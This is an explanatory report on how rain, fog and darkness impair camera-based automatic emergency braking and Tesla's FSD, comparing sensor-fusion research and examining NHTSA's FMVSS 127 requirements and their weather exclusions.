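Outsiders cannot check Tesla's analysis of the nine crashes. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the answers it had marked confidential secret permanently, arguing that rivals could use them and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of a later response, so no public version exists.

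### Whether drivers notice and understand the warning

NHTSA infers from the circumstances of the nine crashes that drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they had to step in. This evidence is indirect, and it cannot show how often alerts work, because drivers who noticed an alert and took over in time are not among the cases.

An alert must come early enough for the driver to stop. At 110 km/h, an attentive driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 9 m/s² needs 98 metres to stop, a distance the car would cover in 3.2 seconds at its initial speed. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a stopped vehicle 98 metres away keeps only about 5 per cent of its contrast. The alert has to respond to the fog itself, because it may be too late to stop by the time the software loses or fails to find a vehicle.

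In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Drivers notice a silent alert only if they look at the screen, and yellow usually signals less urgency than red. Tesla may have wanted to avoid annoying drivers with frequent alerts, which they can learn to ignore. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

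Drivers also interpret a warning based on what the maker has told them. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk, its chief executive, saying it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks Tesla whether such statements imply that the system can do more than it can. In a 2025 email to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, objected to a function that suggested FSD to drivers the car classified as drowsy. Such drivers may be the least able to respond when the cameras fail.

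NHTSA has asked Tesla for its research into whether owners understand FSD's limits in poor visibility, but the agency's letter contains no measurements of that understanding. The case also doesn't show how drivers respond to AEB's "camera unavailable" messages. These messages may not identify which functions have stopped, and a driver in heavy rain may be too busy watching the road to read them. Regulations require malfunction warnings in some cases, but a driver who sees a warning light may not understand what has happened.

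### What the Tesla case means for AEB

The investigation concerns continuous driver assistance, and NHTSA does not report in its summaries whether AEB activated in any of the crashes. The summaries therefore provide no estimate of how often AEB fails in fog or glare, particularly in a car with a single camera.

The most relevant finding is that FSD lost track of lead vehicles. AEB that uses the same images and detection software would probably also have missed those vehicles or detected them late. It might still have done better than FSD, because emergency braking needs less range. At 50 km/h, AEB doesn't need to detect a pedestrian until the car is 18 metres away, and even dense fog may leave enough contrast at that distance.

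A late message is also less dangerous with AEB alone, because the driver is already steering and watching the road and does not have to take over from the car. Under FSD, a driver may have relaxed and be relying on the system to brake.

The case provides little evidence about ordinary rain and darkness, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle "cannot clear" and notes that wipers may clear general rain and headlamps darkness. But wipers and headlamps only partly restore a camera's view, so a degradation detector could pass every test in fog and glare and still miss the camera's loss of range on a wet night.

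## Ways to keep detection working in bad weather

Clearing the glass, cleaning up the image and training on bad weather all help a detector find more pedestrians and vehicles, but they cannot make up for light that never reached the camera. Radar can help because it does not depend on light, but adding another sensor can make detection worse if the software relies on the wrong one.

### Keeping the glass clear

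Cameras on the outside of a car usually have no wiper to clear their view, unlike those behind the windscreen. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) describes a device that blows a curtain of air across the lens to break up and scatter raindrops. A blower sends the air through a tube to a flat nozzle beside the lens. The parts cost less than 100 euros in total, and one blower can serve several cameras.

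A team tested a blower on a research car in December rain with YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector, and recorded 100 seconds in each condition. The detector found the pedestrian in 100 per cent of frames without rain, 8.3 per cent in rain, and 41.6 per cent in rain with the blower on. If misses were random, a tracker that requires three detections in five frames would confirm the pedestrian in about 35 per cent of five-frame sequences with the blower and 0.5 per cent without it. The blower would therefore help a lot, but the tracker would still fail to confirm the pedestrian in most sequences.

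The sample is very small, with one camera and less than two minutes of video per condition. Sabry and colleagues do not report how hard it was raining, and the rain may have changed between the runs. Their result is also weak evidence for how a blower would help an AEB camera behind the windscreen, where a wiper already clears much of the water.

Other ways of clearing an outside lens have drawbacks too. Water-repellent sprays wear off, and special lens coatings reduce the drops but don't keep the lens clear in continuous rain. An ultrasonic cleaner, which vibrates the lens to shake drops off, costs more than 100 euros per camera. A carmaker can place a camera behind the part of the windscreen that the wiper sweeps, run the wiper more often in heavy rain, and heat the glass in front of the camera to remove ice and mist.

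### Restoring the image

Deraining software tries to remove rain from the image before the detector processes it. Xu and Yang (2024), in *Leveraging Scene Geometry and Depth Information for Robust Image Deraining*, trained a network on pairs of images showing the same scene with and without artificial rain. The network compresses the rainy image, then rebuilds a clear image from the compressed version. A second network adds depth information, because rain hides distant objects more than near ones.

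Xu and Yang then ran the YOLOv11 detector on the images before and after deraining. On 4,189 KITTI images with rain added in Photoshop, recall for vehicles rose from 54 to 90 per cent. On city images with both artificial rain and artificial fog, it rose from 63 to 75 per cent. Deraining removed about four-fifths of the misses in the rain-only test and a third in the test with rain and fog. Xu and Yang give no scores for the clear images, so how far recall still falls short of its clear-weather level is unknown, and they did not test pedestrians.

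On the KITTI images, precision fell from 97 to 95 per cent. Because the detector also found many more vehicles, false detections per 100 real vehicles rose from about two to more than four.

More seriously, deraining can erase a real object. The network has no information about what lies behind a drop, so it fills the gap with whatever its training makes likely, which is often empty road. If a drop hides a whole pedestrian, the restored image may show only the road. A degradation detector that looks for blur should therefore check the original image, because it would find nothing wrong with the restored one.

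At night, the wrong noise-removal software can hide features the detector needs. Varathakumaran and Paramanandham tried FastDVDnet, a general-purpose program for removing noise from video, on rainy night scenes. It failed to remove the rain streaks and sometimes added streak-like patterns that covered real vehicle lights.

Restoration also takes time. Xu and Yang's network takes 4.4 milliseconds to process an image of 512 by 512 pixels on a workstation graphics card. A frame of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has eight times as many pixels and would take about 35 milliseconds if the time grew in proportion. That would leave about 5 of the 40 milliseconds between frames for detection.

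### Training on bad weather

A carmaker can also train its networks on images of bad weather. Varathakumaran and Paramanandham trained a network in stages to remove rain from night images. They began with clean images, moved through three levels of increasingly heavy artificial rain, and finished with a mixture that included real rainy frames. Starting with easy images helps the network learn to preserve faint lights before it has to separate them from heavy rain.

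With this network removing rain before detection, recall for vehicle lights on rainy nights rose from 78 to 89 per cent, and the share of successful early warnings from 66 to 89 per cent. But the comparison was with a detector that had no rain removal, so it does not show how much the staged training contributed. There is no score for dry nights. The method detects headlamps and tail lamps, so it does not detect pedestrians.

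The frame rate fell from 20 to 14 frames a second. A tracker that needed five frames to confirm an object would take 0.29 seconds instead of 0.20, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 1.2 metres in the extra time.

Training works only for situations that the training images contain. *DinoRADE* (2026), a detector that combines a camera with radar, was trained on data that included many pedestrians in fog but none in rain. Its average precision for pedestrians was 51 per cent in fog and zero in rain. People walk less in the rain, so a carmaker that only collects ordinary driving footage will have few images of pedestrians in rain.

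Simulated weather can fill such gaps, but Agnihotri and colleagues found that standard artificial fog and brightness changes were poor proxies for real fog and darkness. Sezgin and colleagues' tests in a dark hall showed that training cannot make up for missing light.

### What radar, lidar and thermal cameras add

Bad weather affects radar less than it affects lidar or cameras. In *Demo 2 Vehicle demonstrator for object detection in adverse weather conditions* (2021), Löffler, Gloger and colleagues placed a pedestrian dummy with moving legs at eight positions in the CARISSMA hall and recorded it in rain of 16 and 98 mm/h and in fog with visibility above and below 20 metres. The weather clearly reduced the lidar's detections of the dummy but affected the radar only mildly. Fog badly impaired the camera, and drops collecting on the windscreen could blind it.

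Radar and lidar can also produce false detections. At one position in heavy rain, the radar picked up individual drops, and when the researchers turned the car by 60 degrees, reflections from the edge of the road overloaded it. The lidar picked up so many drops in heavy rain that the swing of the dummy's legs no longer stood out. Software can filter out some of these false points. CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* describes a European project that does this for lidar.

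Thermal cameras help most with detecting pedestrians in the dark. Ordinary windscreen glass blocks the infrared radiation these cameras record, so a carmaker must either mount the camera outside, where it is exposed to rain and dirt, or build a special window into the windscreen. None of the comparisons below includes a thermal camera.

*RADE-Net* (2026) collects results for several combinations of sensors on K-Radar, a South Korean dataset recorded in many kinds of weather. The dataset's radar is 4D, which means it measures height as well as distance, direction and speed.

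| Sensors and detector | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (Voxel-RCNN) | 81.8% | 48.8% | 47.1% | 46.9% | 37.2% |
| Camera and lidar (MixedFusion) | 84.5% | 53.3% | 55.3% | 49.6% | 44.9% |
| Camera and radar (DPFT) | 55.7% | 63.1% | 49.0% | 51.6% | 50.5% |
| Camera and radar (EchoFusion) | 51.5% | 55.0% | 43.2% | 14.2% | 40.2% |
| Radar (RTNH) | 49.9% | 52.8% | 42.0% | 41.5% | 44.5% |

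*Average precision in 3D for cars, from RADE-Net.*

Lidar was by far the most accurate in normal weather but lost more than half its accuracy in heavy snow, where radar alone did better. DPFT beat radar alone in every condition shown. EchoFusion uses the same two kinds of sensor but scored a third as high as radar alone in sleet, so how the software combines the sensors matters as much as the sensors. The road scenes differ between conditions, which may be why radar scored higher in fog than in normal weather.

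### How fusion resolves disagreement

The simplest fusion rules either accept an object that any one sensor reports or require both sensors to agree. Suppose that in fog a camera finds 40 per cent of pedestrians and radar independently finds 70 per cent. A car that accepts either sensor's report finds 82 per cent, while a car that requires both finds 28 per cent, which is fewer than with the camera alone. But accepting either report also lets through the false alarms of both sensors, and makers have strong reasons to avoid unwanted braking.

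*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tests a method in which radar detects a possible obstacle and the software confirms it only if that part of the camera image contains enough edges. In 317 cases, the method confirmed 99.4 per cent of the real obstacles, and 66 per cent of its confirmations were correct. In the evening it confirmed every real obstacle, but only 27 per cent of its confirmations were correct, because street lamps and reflective surfaces also produce edges. Fog would probably cause the opposite error, because it weakens edges and could make the software reject a real pedestrian that the radar had detected.

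A better method gives each sensor a weight according to its expected error. For two distance estimates Z₁ and Z₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the combined estimate is

Z = (Z₁/σ₁² + Z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose radar measures the distance to a pedestrian as 40 metres, with a typical error of 0.5 metres, and a camera in spray measures it as 44 metres, with a typical error of 4 metres. Weighting the measurements by these errors gives a combined estimate of 40.1 metres, so the camera's reading barely affects the result. But if the software still assumes the camera's clear-air error of 0.5 metres, it calculates 42 metres. In a last-moment stop, a car that brakes 2 metres too late hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

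Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, measured how much an impaired camera can harm detection. They added a camera to two detectors that use lidar and 4D radar, L4DR and 3D-LRF, and sorted the K-Radar recordings by how much of the camera's view the weather had covered.

| Detector and sensors | Clear view | Partly covered | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
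| L4DR, camera added | 81.5% | 77.5% | 55.6% |
| L4DR, camera weighted by reliability | 80.4% | 82.1% | 59.0% |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8% | 73.0% | 38.8% |
| 3D-LRF, camera added | 69.8% | 68.8% | 25.4% |
| 3D-LRF, camera weighted by reliability | 72.2% | 74.5% | 38.4% |

*Average precision for cars, judged by their position as seen from above, from Park and colleagues.*

A camera with a clear view improved both detectors, but a fully covered one cut 3D-LRF's score by a third. Park and colleagues' method estimates a reliability R between 0 and 1 for each part of the image, then multiplies the camera's signal there by 0.2 + 0.8R. This removed almost all of the harm from covered cameras and kept most of the benefit from clear ones. Partly covered cameras had made detection worse, but with this method they improved it, because the software could still use the clear parts of the image.

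The network learns these reliabilities by comparing the camera's signal with the lidar and radar signals at the same place, using images that people have labelled as clean or covered. Without the labels, weighting lowered L4DR's overall score from 78.6 to 76.4 per cent. Fusion in bad weather therefore depends on judging the camera's condition correctly, which degradation detection also has to do. With L4DR, the full system processed only about four frames a second, which is too slow for emergency braking.

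### The SAFE-UP demonstrator

The European Union's SAFE-UP project, which ended in 2023, set out to improve the detection of pedestrians and cyclists in bad weather. Löffler and colleagues' measurements were an early part of this work. The partners combined video with radar because radar performance remained "quite high" in bad weather, according to Connected Automated Driving's *SAFE-UP*. The target for the project's active safety prototypes was a sensitivity (recall) above 90 per cent and a specificity above 85 per cent, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. Specificity is the share of harmless situations in which the system does nothing.

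The researchers used the hall measurements to build a "weather filter" that reduced the sensors' performance in simulated crashes. They then estimated how many crashes and injuries the improved detection would prevent. Kolk, Kovaceva and colleagues (2023) report in *Overall SAFE-UP impact* that the safety benefit was negligible, and they left the demonstrator out of the project's overall estimate.

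The speeds involved may explain part of this. In one common type of bad-weather crash, a pedestrian crosses from the left in plain view. Löffler and colleagues give a median initial car speed of 48 km/h for crashes of this type in which someone was killed or seriously injured. With half a second for confirmation and 6 m/s² of braking on a wet road, a car at that speed must detect the pedestrian about 21 metres away to stop in time. At such speeds, a sensor that extends the detection range in rain from 40 to 80 metres prevents few extra crashes. Fusion may still help on faster roads, or when a drop on the glass hides a pedestrian at close range.

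### Camera-only and fused detection compared

The available comparisons of cameras and radar are indirect evidence for AEB. The best evidence would be a test in natural rain of two AEB systems that differ only in whether they have radar. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) compares camera and radar as inputs to a language model that describes the road scene. The camera version's F1 score was 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, while the radar versions stayed above 0.44 in all conditions. None of the training recordings showed fog or light snow, which may have hurt the camera version most. Mahin and colleagues' detectors lost far less accuracy on real foggy roads than this camera version did.

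*Reproducing and Extending RaDelft 4D Radar with Camera-Assisted Labels* (2025) compared how well software labelled objects in fog using camera images with and without radar. Adding radar generally improved the labels when visibility was about 20 metres, but not when it was about 75 or 150 metres.

The Belgian research centre imec measured how long systems took to detect pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. According to imec's *Radar and video*, a camera alone took 725 milliseconds. Adding radar reduced the delay to only 696 milliseconds when each sensor detected objects separately and software combined the results afterwards, but to 411 milliseconds when the sensors shared information early.

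A car at 50 km/h travels 4.4 metres in the 314 milliseconds saved. If braking that would only just have stopped the car in time began that much later, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. However, imec is reporting on its own method. It describes the conditions as difficult weather and traffic, but it tested the method on selected scenes at dusk or night with many partly hidden road users, so the result is evidence about darkness and crowded streets rather than rain.

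ADAC, the German motoring club, drove new cars at 30 km/h towards a stationary vehicle and a crossing pedestrian in a weather hall. 4activeSystems, which supplied the dummies, reports in *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog* that many cars failed to detect the targets reliably in dense fog, but the Mercedes CLA performed well even in dense fog and darkness. 4activeSystems does not list each car's sensors, so it is unclear whether radar made the difference.

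### The dispute over removing radar

Elon Musk has argued that adding radar or lidar can make a car less safe, because their readings will sometimes conflict with the cameras' and the software must choose between them. Tesla also argues that people drive by sight, so a network trained on enough driving should need only cameras. Its customers' cars can supply footage of rare situations that smaller fleets never encounter.

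Tesla also had practical reasons for choosing cameras in 2015 and 2016. Huxiu's *特斯拉FSD入华挑战* (2026), a Chinese commentary critical of the company, says that a lidar then cost up to 75,000 dollars and that fusion software was immature and prone to misjudgements and delays.

Critics reply that a safety function needs sensors that fail for different reasons. Fog or low sun can blind every camera on a car at once, so eight cameras offer little more protection than one. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis with cameras, radar and lidar, is the most prominent company making this argument. Its chief executive says that camera-only systems cannot support full autonomy (TechRadar, *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*). But a driverless taxi has nobody to take over, so it needs more reliable detection than AEB does.

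Musk is right that disagreement between sensors can do harm, as Park and colleagues' results and EchoFusion's results in sleet clearly show. But the camera was the impaired sensor in Park and colleagues' tests, so removing the lidar and radar would have left only the camera. Giving the camera less weight solved most of the problem. Removing radar did not end unwanted braking in Teslas, since NHTSA linked some of it to the change to cameras alone.

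The argument that cameras and data are enough has good support in clear conditions. In Di Lillo and colleagues' dry tests, the camera-only car ranked fourth of 13 at preventing collisions with vehicles. Tesla's camera-based system outperformed local systems in a comparison of driver-assistance systems in China, according to Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self driving tech tests*. The 2026 Model Y was also the first car to pass a new set of US government tests, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*.

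None of these results shows that cameras are enough in fog or heavy rain, and darkness remains a problem even for Tesla. In October 2026 Musk said that hard-to-see pets limit the company's robotaxis at night (Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). More training footage can teach a network to use faint detail, but it cannot help if the image contains no trace of the animal. NHTSA's open investigation of how Tesla detects camera degradation raises a related doubt, because a car without radar depends entirely on that detection.

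The critics' argument also has limits, because camera and radar failures are not independent in some weather. If each sensor failed 10 per cent of the time in snow, independent failures would coincide 1 per cent of the time. But if packed snow covering both sensors caused half of each one's failures, they would fail together at least 5 per cent of the time. Radar also cannot help if the software does not act on a radar detection until the camera confirms it.

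The evidence favours adding radar to AEB for fog, glare and darkness, provided the software can detect when the camera is impaired. The evidence for adding radar is much weaker for light and moderate rain, because nobody has published a comparison that isolates radar's effect on braking.

### A cheap system in every car or a better one in fewer

Even if fusion works better, a cheaper camera-only system could save more lives by being fitted to more cars. If a camera-only system prevents 20 per cent of a certain kind of death and a fused one prevents 30 per cent, the fused system must be fitted to at least two-thirds of cars to save as many lives as the camera-only system fitted to all of them. This was a strong argument when AEB was an expensive option, and it still is in countries where many new cars lack it.

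Nearly every new car in the United States already has AEB, so the question now is whether adding radar is worth the money. At Reddy and Liu's prices of 100 to 300 dollars, fitting it to all of the roughly 16 million cars sold each year would cost 1.6 to 4.8 billion dollars, less whatever makers already spend on it. About 7,000 pedestrians die on American roads each year. If pedestrian AEB fails completely in rain, fixing it would prevent 3% of these deaths by the earlier rough estimate, or about 210 a year once every car on the road had the better system. Radar would then cost about 8 to 23 million dollars per death prevented. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about 14 million dollars, so radar might or might not be worth its cost.

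If AEB failed completely on unlit streets and radar also fixed that failure, radar could prevent up to 840 deaths a year, at a cost of 2 to 6 million dollars per death prevented. These figures overstate the benefit for pedestrians, because AEB does not fail completely in rain and radar would not fix every failure, but they leave out injuries and collisions between vehicles.

Sensors are getting cheaper, which weakens the case for leaving them out. Huxiu reports that even lidar is now standard on two Chinese cars that cost 80,000 and 90,000 yuan (roughly 11,000 to 13,000 dollars).

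## What regulations require before a car is sold

Neither the US standard for AEB nor the UN regulation that Europe applies requires tests in rain, fog or snow. The US standard includes pedestrian tests in the dark, but manufacturers do not have to comply with it until September 2029 at the earliest. The UN regulation includes only daylight tests, although it does not allow the system to switch itself off merely because conditions are worse than on the test track.

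### Self-certification and type approval

Under the US system of self-certification, manufacturers declare that their cars comply, and no authority tests them before they go on sale. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, which issued the standard in 2024, explains how the agency checks cars afterwards. NHTSA aims to buy them on the open market without telling the manufacturer, so that it tests what customers get. Where the standard gives a range of speeds, NHTSA may test at any speed within it, and it does not usually allow repeat runs. If a car fails, NHTSA raises the failure with the manufacturer.

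Europe uses type approval, in which a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. A test body runs or witnesses the tests on a sample car and reviews the maker's technical documents.

The difference affects how each regulatory system can deal with weather. US law requires safety standards to be practicable and to use objective terms, which favours track tests with a clear pass or fail. Rain is hard to include in such a test because even a small field of artificial rain can vary widely from point to point, as Xia and colleagues found. An approval authority can also ask the maker to explain how the braking system behaves in untested conditions.

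### Speeds in the US standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 covers cars, SUVs, pickups and vans of up to 4,536 kg. The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out these tests:

| Test | Speed of the car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 10–80 km/h | Day |
| Stopped vehicle, driver brakes too weakly | 70–100 km/h | Day |
| Vehicle ahead at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | Day |
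| Vehicle ahead at 20 km/h, driver brakes too weakly | 70–100 km/h | Day |
| Vehicle ahead brakes, with or without weak braking by the driver | 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Adult walks across from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult runs across from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child crosses from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult stands in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Day and night |
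| Adult walks ahead in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | Day and night |

*Tests in FMVSS 127, from eCFR.*

In the tests with weak braking, a machine presses the pedal about one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at only 0.4 g, and AEB must supply the rest of the braking. In every test with a vehicle or pedestrian dummy in the way, the car fails if it touches the dummy.

The child test leaves the least time. The dummy moves at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars and comes into clear view about 2.2 metres, or 1.6 seconds, from the centre of the approaching car's path. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 9 m/s² must start braking 0.8 seconds before it would reach the dummy, which leaves about 0.8 seconds to detect the dummy, confirm the detection and build up brake pressure.

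The standard also requires AEB to work at speeds that NHTSA does not test. The system must warn and brake for vehicles at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for pedestrians between 10 and 73 km/h, but the standard sets no minimum speed reduction outside the tested speeds.

Automatic braking can reduce the risk of death even when it starts too late to prevent a crash, as an example from NHTSA shows. A car that brakes at 0.7 g must start about 37 metres from a stopped vehicle to pass the test at 80 km/h. If the same car approaches at 145 km/h and starts braking at the same distance, it hits the vehicle at 119 km/h. NHTSA estimates that this reduction in speed lowers the risk of death from almost 20 per cent to 6.8 per cent, with little or no extra sensor range.

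### The dispute over the no-contact rule

Carmakers wanted NHTSA's standard to allow some contact at higher speeds, as UN Regulation 152 does. Volkswagen submitted an analysis suggesting that today's cars can protect their occupants from severe injury in collisions at up to 50 km/h, though it said the analysis was not statistically significant. NHTSA replied that only about 1 per cent of deaths in rear-end crashes happen on roads with speed limits of 40 km/h or less, so a rule that required full avoidance only up to about that speed would miss most of the problem.

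After NHTSA issued the standard, the industry asked it to permit contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven test runs. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, cited tests of three vehicles in which the time to collision (TTC) at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. NHTSA (2024) refused both requests.

That variation matters when any contact counts as a failure. If a car at 80 km/h brakes at 9 m/s² but starts 0.15 seconds after the last moment at which it could have stopped in time, it hits the vehicle ahead at 28 km/h. The maker therefore has to make the system brake earlier, which makes unwanted braking more likely. The industry's concern is reasonable, but the request to allow contact at up to 10 km/h would not have covered a delay this long.

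NHTSA's main evidence that carmakers can comply is the 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid, which the agency says avoided collisions in all its test conditions up to the maximum speeds. The car cost less than the market average, and Toyota had not designed it for the standard. However, NHTSA also reports that in the hardest night-time test, the Corolla avoided the dummy in two of five runs and touched it at about 5 km/h or less in the other three. Each of those three runs would fail under a rule that allows one attempt.

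The trend is stronger evidence for NHTSA's position. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h, the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run rose from 10 per cent for model year 2023 to 56 per cent for 2024.

### Pedestrian tests in the dark

The night tests in FMVSS 127 are the most demanding for a camera. Ambient light must be no more than 0.2 lux, about the level on a moonlit road without street lamps, and the car must pass once with its lower beams and once with its upper beams. NHTSA included these tests because 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

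Several manufacturers wanted street lighting on the track, or permission to use headlamps that adjust their beam automatically. Hyundai's American technical centre argued that 82 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in urban areas, where the test's light level of 0.2 lux is unrepresentative. NHTSA kept the darker test because a system that works in the dark should also work under street lamps. It kept the lower-beam test because drivers seldom use their upper beams. When IIHS observed 3,200 vehicles with no other traffic close by, only 18 per cent had their upper beams on.

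NHTSA tested six cars from model year 2023 under these conditions.

| Night test | Passed with upper beams | Passed with lower beams |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses from the right | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Pedestrian stands in the car's path | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Pedestrian walks ahead in the same direction | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

*Results from NHTSA's 2024 document.*

Lower-beam headlights made every test harder, as expected, because the camera depends on light reflected by the pedestrian. The cars did worst when the pedestrian was walking ahead of them, even though a pedestrian in that position does not enter the path suddenly.

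The standard does not test braking for other vehicles in the dark. NHTSA found that cars performed about as well by night as by day in its own tests with a vehicle target. It also reasoned that a system able to detect a pedestrian at night might detect tail lamps and reflectors, and that radar works equally well in any light. The point about radar does not apply to camera-only cars, and Perez and colleagues' production-grade camera detected a dummy car much less often at night. The lack of a night test may therefore matter more for cars without radar.

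### How NHTSA answered comments on weather

FMVSS 127 rules out testing during precipitation, or when fog, smoke or ash affects visibility. The track must be dry and give very good grip, the temperature must be between 0 and 40 °C, and the sensors and the windscreen in front of them must be clean.

These limits affect both the image and the brakes. At 37 metres, the distance in NHTSA's example, a vehicle seen through fog with 100 metres' visibility keeps only a third of its contrast. A car that barely passes the 80 km/h test by braking at 9 m/s² would hit the same stopped vehicle at about 46 km/h on a wet road that allows only 6 m/s², even if its camera worked perfectly.

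NHTSA's 2023 proposal for the standard would have required AEB to keep functioning "in all environments, not just the test track environment". Commenters objected that the proposal did not specify those environments. NHTSA agreed that manufacturers needed to know what they were certifying, and that automatic braking may be unsafe in some conditions. It concluded that it could not easily list those conditions, so it limited the requirement to the conditions of the track tests. It encourages manufacturers to build systems that work in a wider range of conditions, but does not require this.

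Taken literally, the standard would therefore let a carmaker switch AEB off whenever it rained, as long as the car showed the driver a warning light. NHTSA could still treat such a design as a safety defect, because its power to investigate defects does not depend on this standard.

The agency justifies its focus partly with crash data showing that about 72 per cent of fatal rear-end crashes, and 74 per cent of rear-end crashes with injuries, happen in clear weather. That is a good reason to test in clear weather first, but more than a quarter of these crashes happen in conditions that the standard does not test.

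NHTSA's daylight tests also exclude low sun. The agency does not test when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of straight ahead of or behind the car. It says that such light can cause sensor anomalies and unrepeatable results. Makers of lidar and thermal sensors wanted direct sunlight included. NHTSA accepted that it is a real danger on the road but said that it had too little data and that gathering more would delay the rule.

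### No sensor required

FMVSS 127 requires only that a car pass its tests. It does not require radar, lidar or any other particular sensor, although suppliers of infrared and lidar sensors argued that their products work better in the dark.

Honda, which sells a camera-only Civic, told NHTSA that the camera is the primary sensor for detecting pedestrians, and that the night tests demand more than current cameras can reliably do and would lead to excessive false activations. Honda also said that an object at long range covers too few pixels, and that higher resolution would require new sensors and more processing power.

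NHTSA answered that other sensors and combinations of sensors already detect pedestrian dummies in these conditions. It said it does not have to limit the standard to what one manufacturer's chosen sensors can do, and that Honda may need new software and possibly new hardware.

The standard may therefore lead some makers of camera-only cars to improve their cameras or add radar to cope with darkness. It gives them no such reason to prepare for fog or rain, where radar can work much better than a camera.

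### False-activation tests

The standard has two tests for unwanted braking, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, 2.4 metres wide and 3.7 metres long. In the other, it drives between two stationary cars whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 metres apart. NHTSA runs each test with and without the driver braking.

Both tests limit added braking to 0.25 g. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, objected that passengers would notice braking that hard. NHTSA replied that the limit applies to peak added braking, not the average, so the brief but noticeable pulse that Consumer Reports had in mind would probably fail. Volkswagen wanted to drop the tests because it saw no comparable situation on real roads.

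A flat steel plate mainly challenges radar, because metal reflects radio waves strongly. A camera is more likely to mistake a shadow for an obstacle, but the standard excludes bridges, gantries and overhead signs from the test route, so their shadows are unlikely to appear in a test. NHTSA acknowledges that the tests are "by no means comprehensive" and says that excessive unwanted braking may count as a safety defect. It considered requiring cars to record data whenever AEB cut their speed by more than 20 km/h, which would have helped show how often unwanted braking happens, but left that for a possible later rule.

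### Warning the driver about a blocked camera

FMVSS 127 requires the car to check continuously for malfunctions, including "performance degradation caused solely by sensor obstructions". It must show a warning light, which the standard calls a telltale, if it detects a malfunction or if the system adjusts itself so that it can no longer meet the performance requirements.

NHTSA explains that under this rule, the car must tell the driver if snow on the sensors keeps AEB from meeting the requirements. The car does not have to show a warning if the weather only makes AEB less effective, for example by lengthening the stopping distance, and the system has not adjusted itself.

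This gap covers the kind of degradation that cars detect least well. Mud or ice on the windscreen is plainly an obstruction, but fog leaves the camera uncovered. A car must inform the driver if it recognises fog and reduces its braking performance, but it can leave the warning light off if it fails to recognise the fog. The rule could discourage makers from adding fog detection, since every correct detection might trigger a warning that annoys their customers.

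The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Consumer Reports and ITS America, a transport technology association, had asked for an even narrower requirement, with the warning limited to hardware or software failures. The Alliance argued that a broader rule would produce too many messages, some of them misleading. IIHS raised a different problem. One car gave no warning after a crash misaligned its radar, and another gave none after a new windscreen left its camera misaligned.

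The standard includes no procedure for testing the warning. The supplier ZF suggested putting tape over the camera, and Mobileye suggested blocking the camera or radar completely. NHTSA again declined to add a procedure in its 2024 reply to petitions, but its 2026 proposal would establish one. A test with tape would show whether a car detects a fully blocked camera, but not whether it detects one that has lost half its range.

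NHTSA also declined to require that AEB stop braking when the system detects a malfunction. A maker may therefore let AEB keep braking for whatever an impaired camera can still detect, as long as the warning light is on. Makers may not give drivers a general off switch, but they may let AEB switch off in certain cases, such as when the driver selects a towing mode.

### The court challenge and the proposed delay

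NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024 under a 2021 law that requires AEB on all new passenger vehicles. It estimated that each year the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries. In November 2024 it clarified the warning signals and corrected the child test, but kept the main requirements. Those changes took effect on 20 March 2025, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network.

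On 17 January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. Its *Petition for Review* (2025) does not set out the legal arguments. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, had already called NHTSA's refusal to change the main requirements "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and raise prices without really improving safety.

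The court has not ruled on the challenge. In February 2025, the government asked it to put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the standard, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The court agreed, and the case was still on hold in April 2026. In a status report of 23 March 2026, the government said it was preparing to propose a two-year extension.

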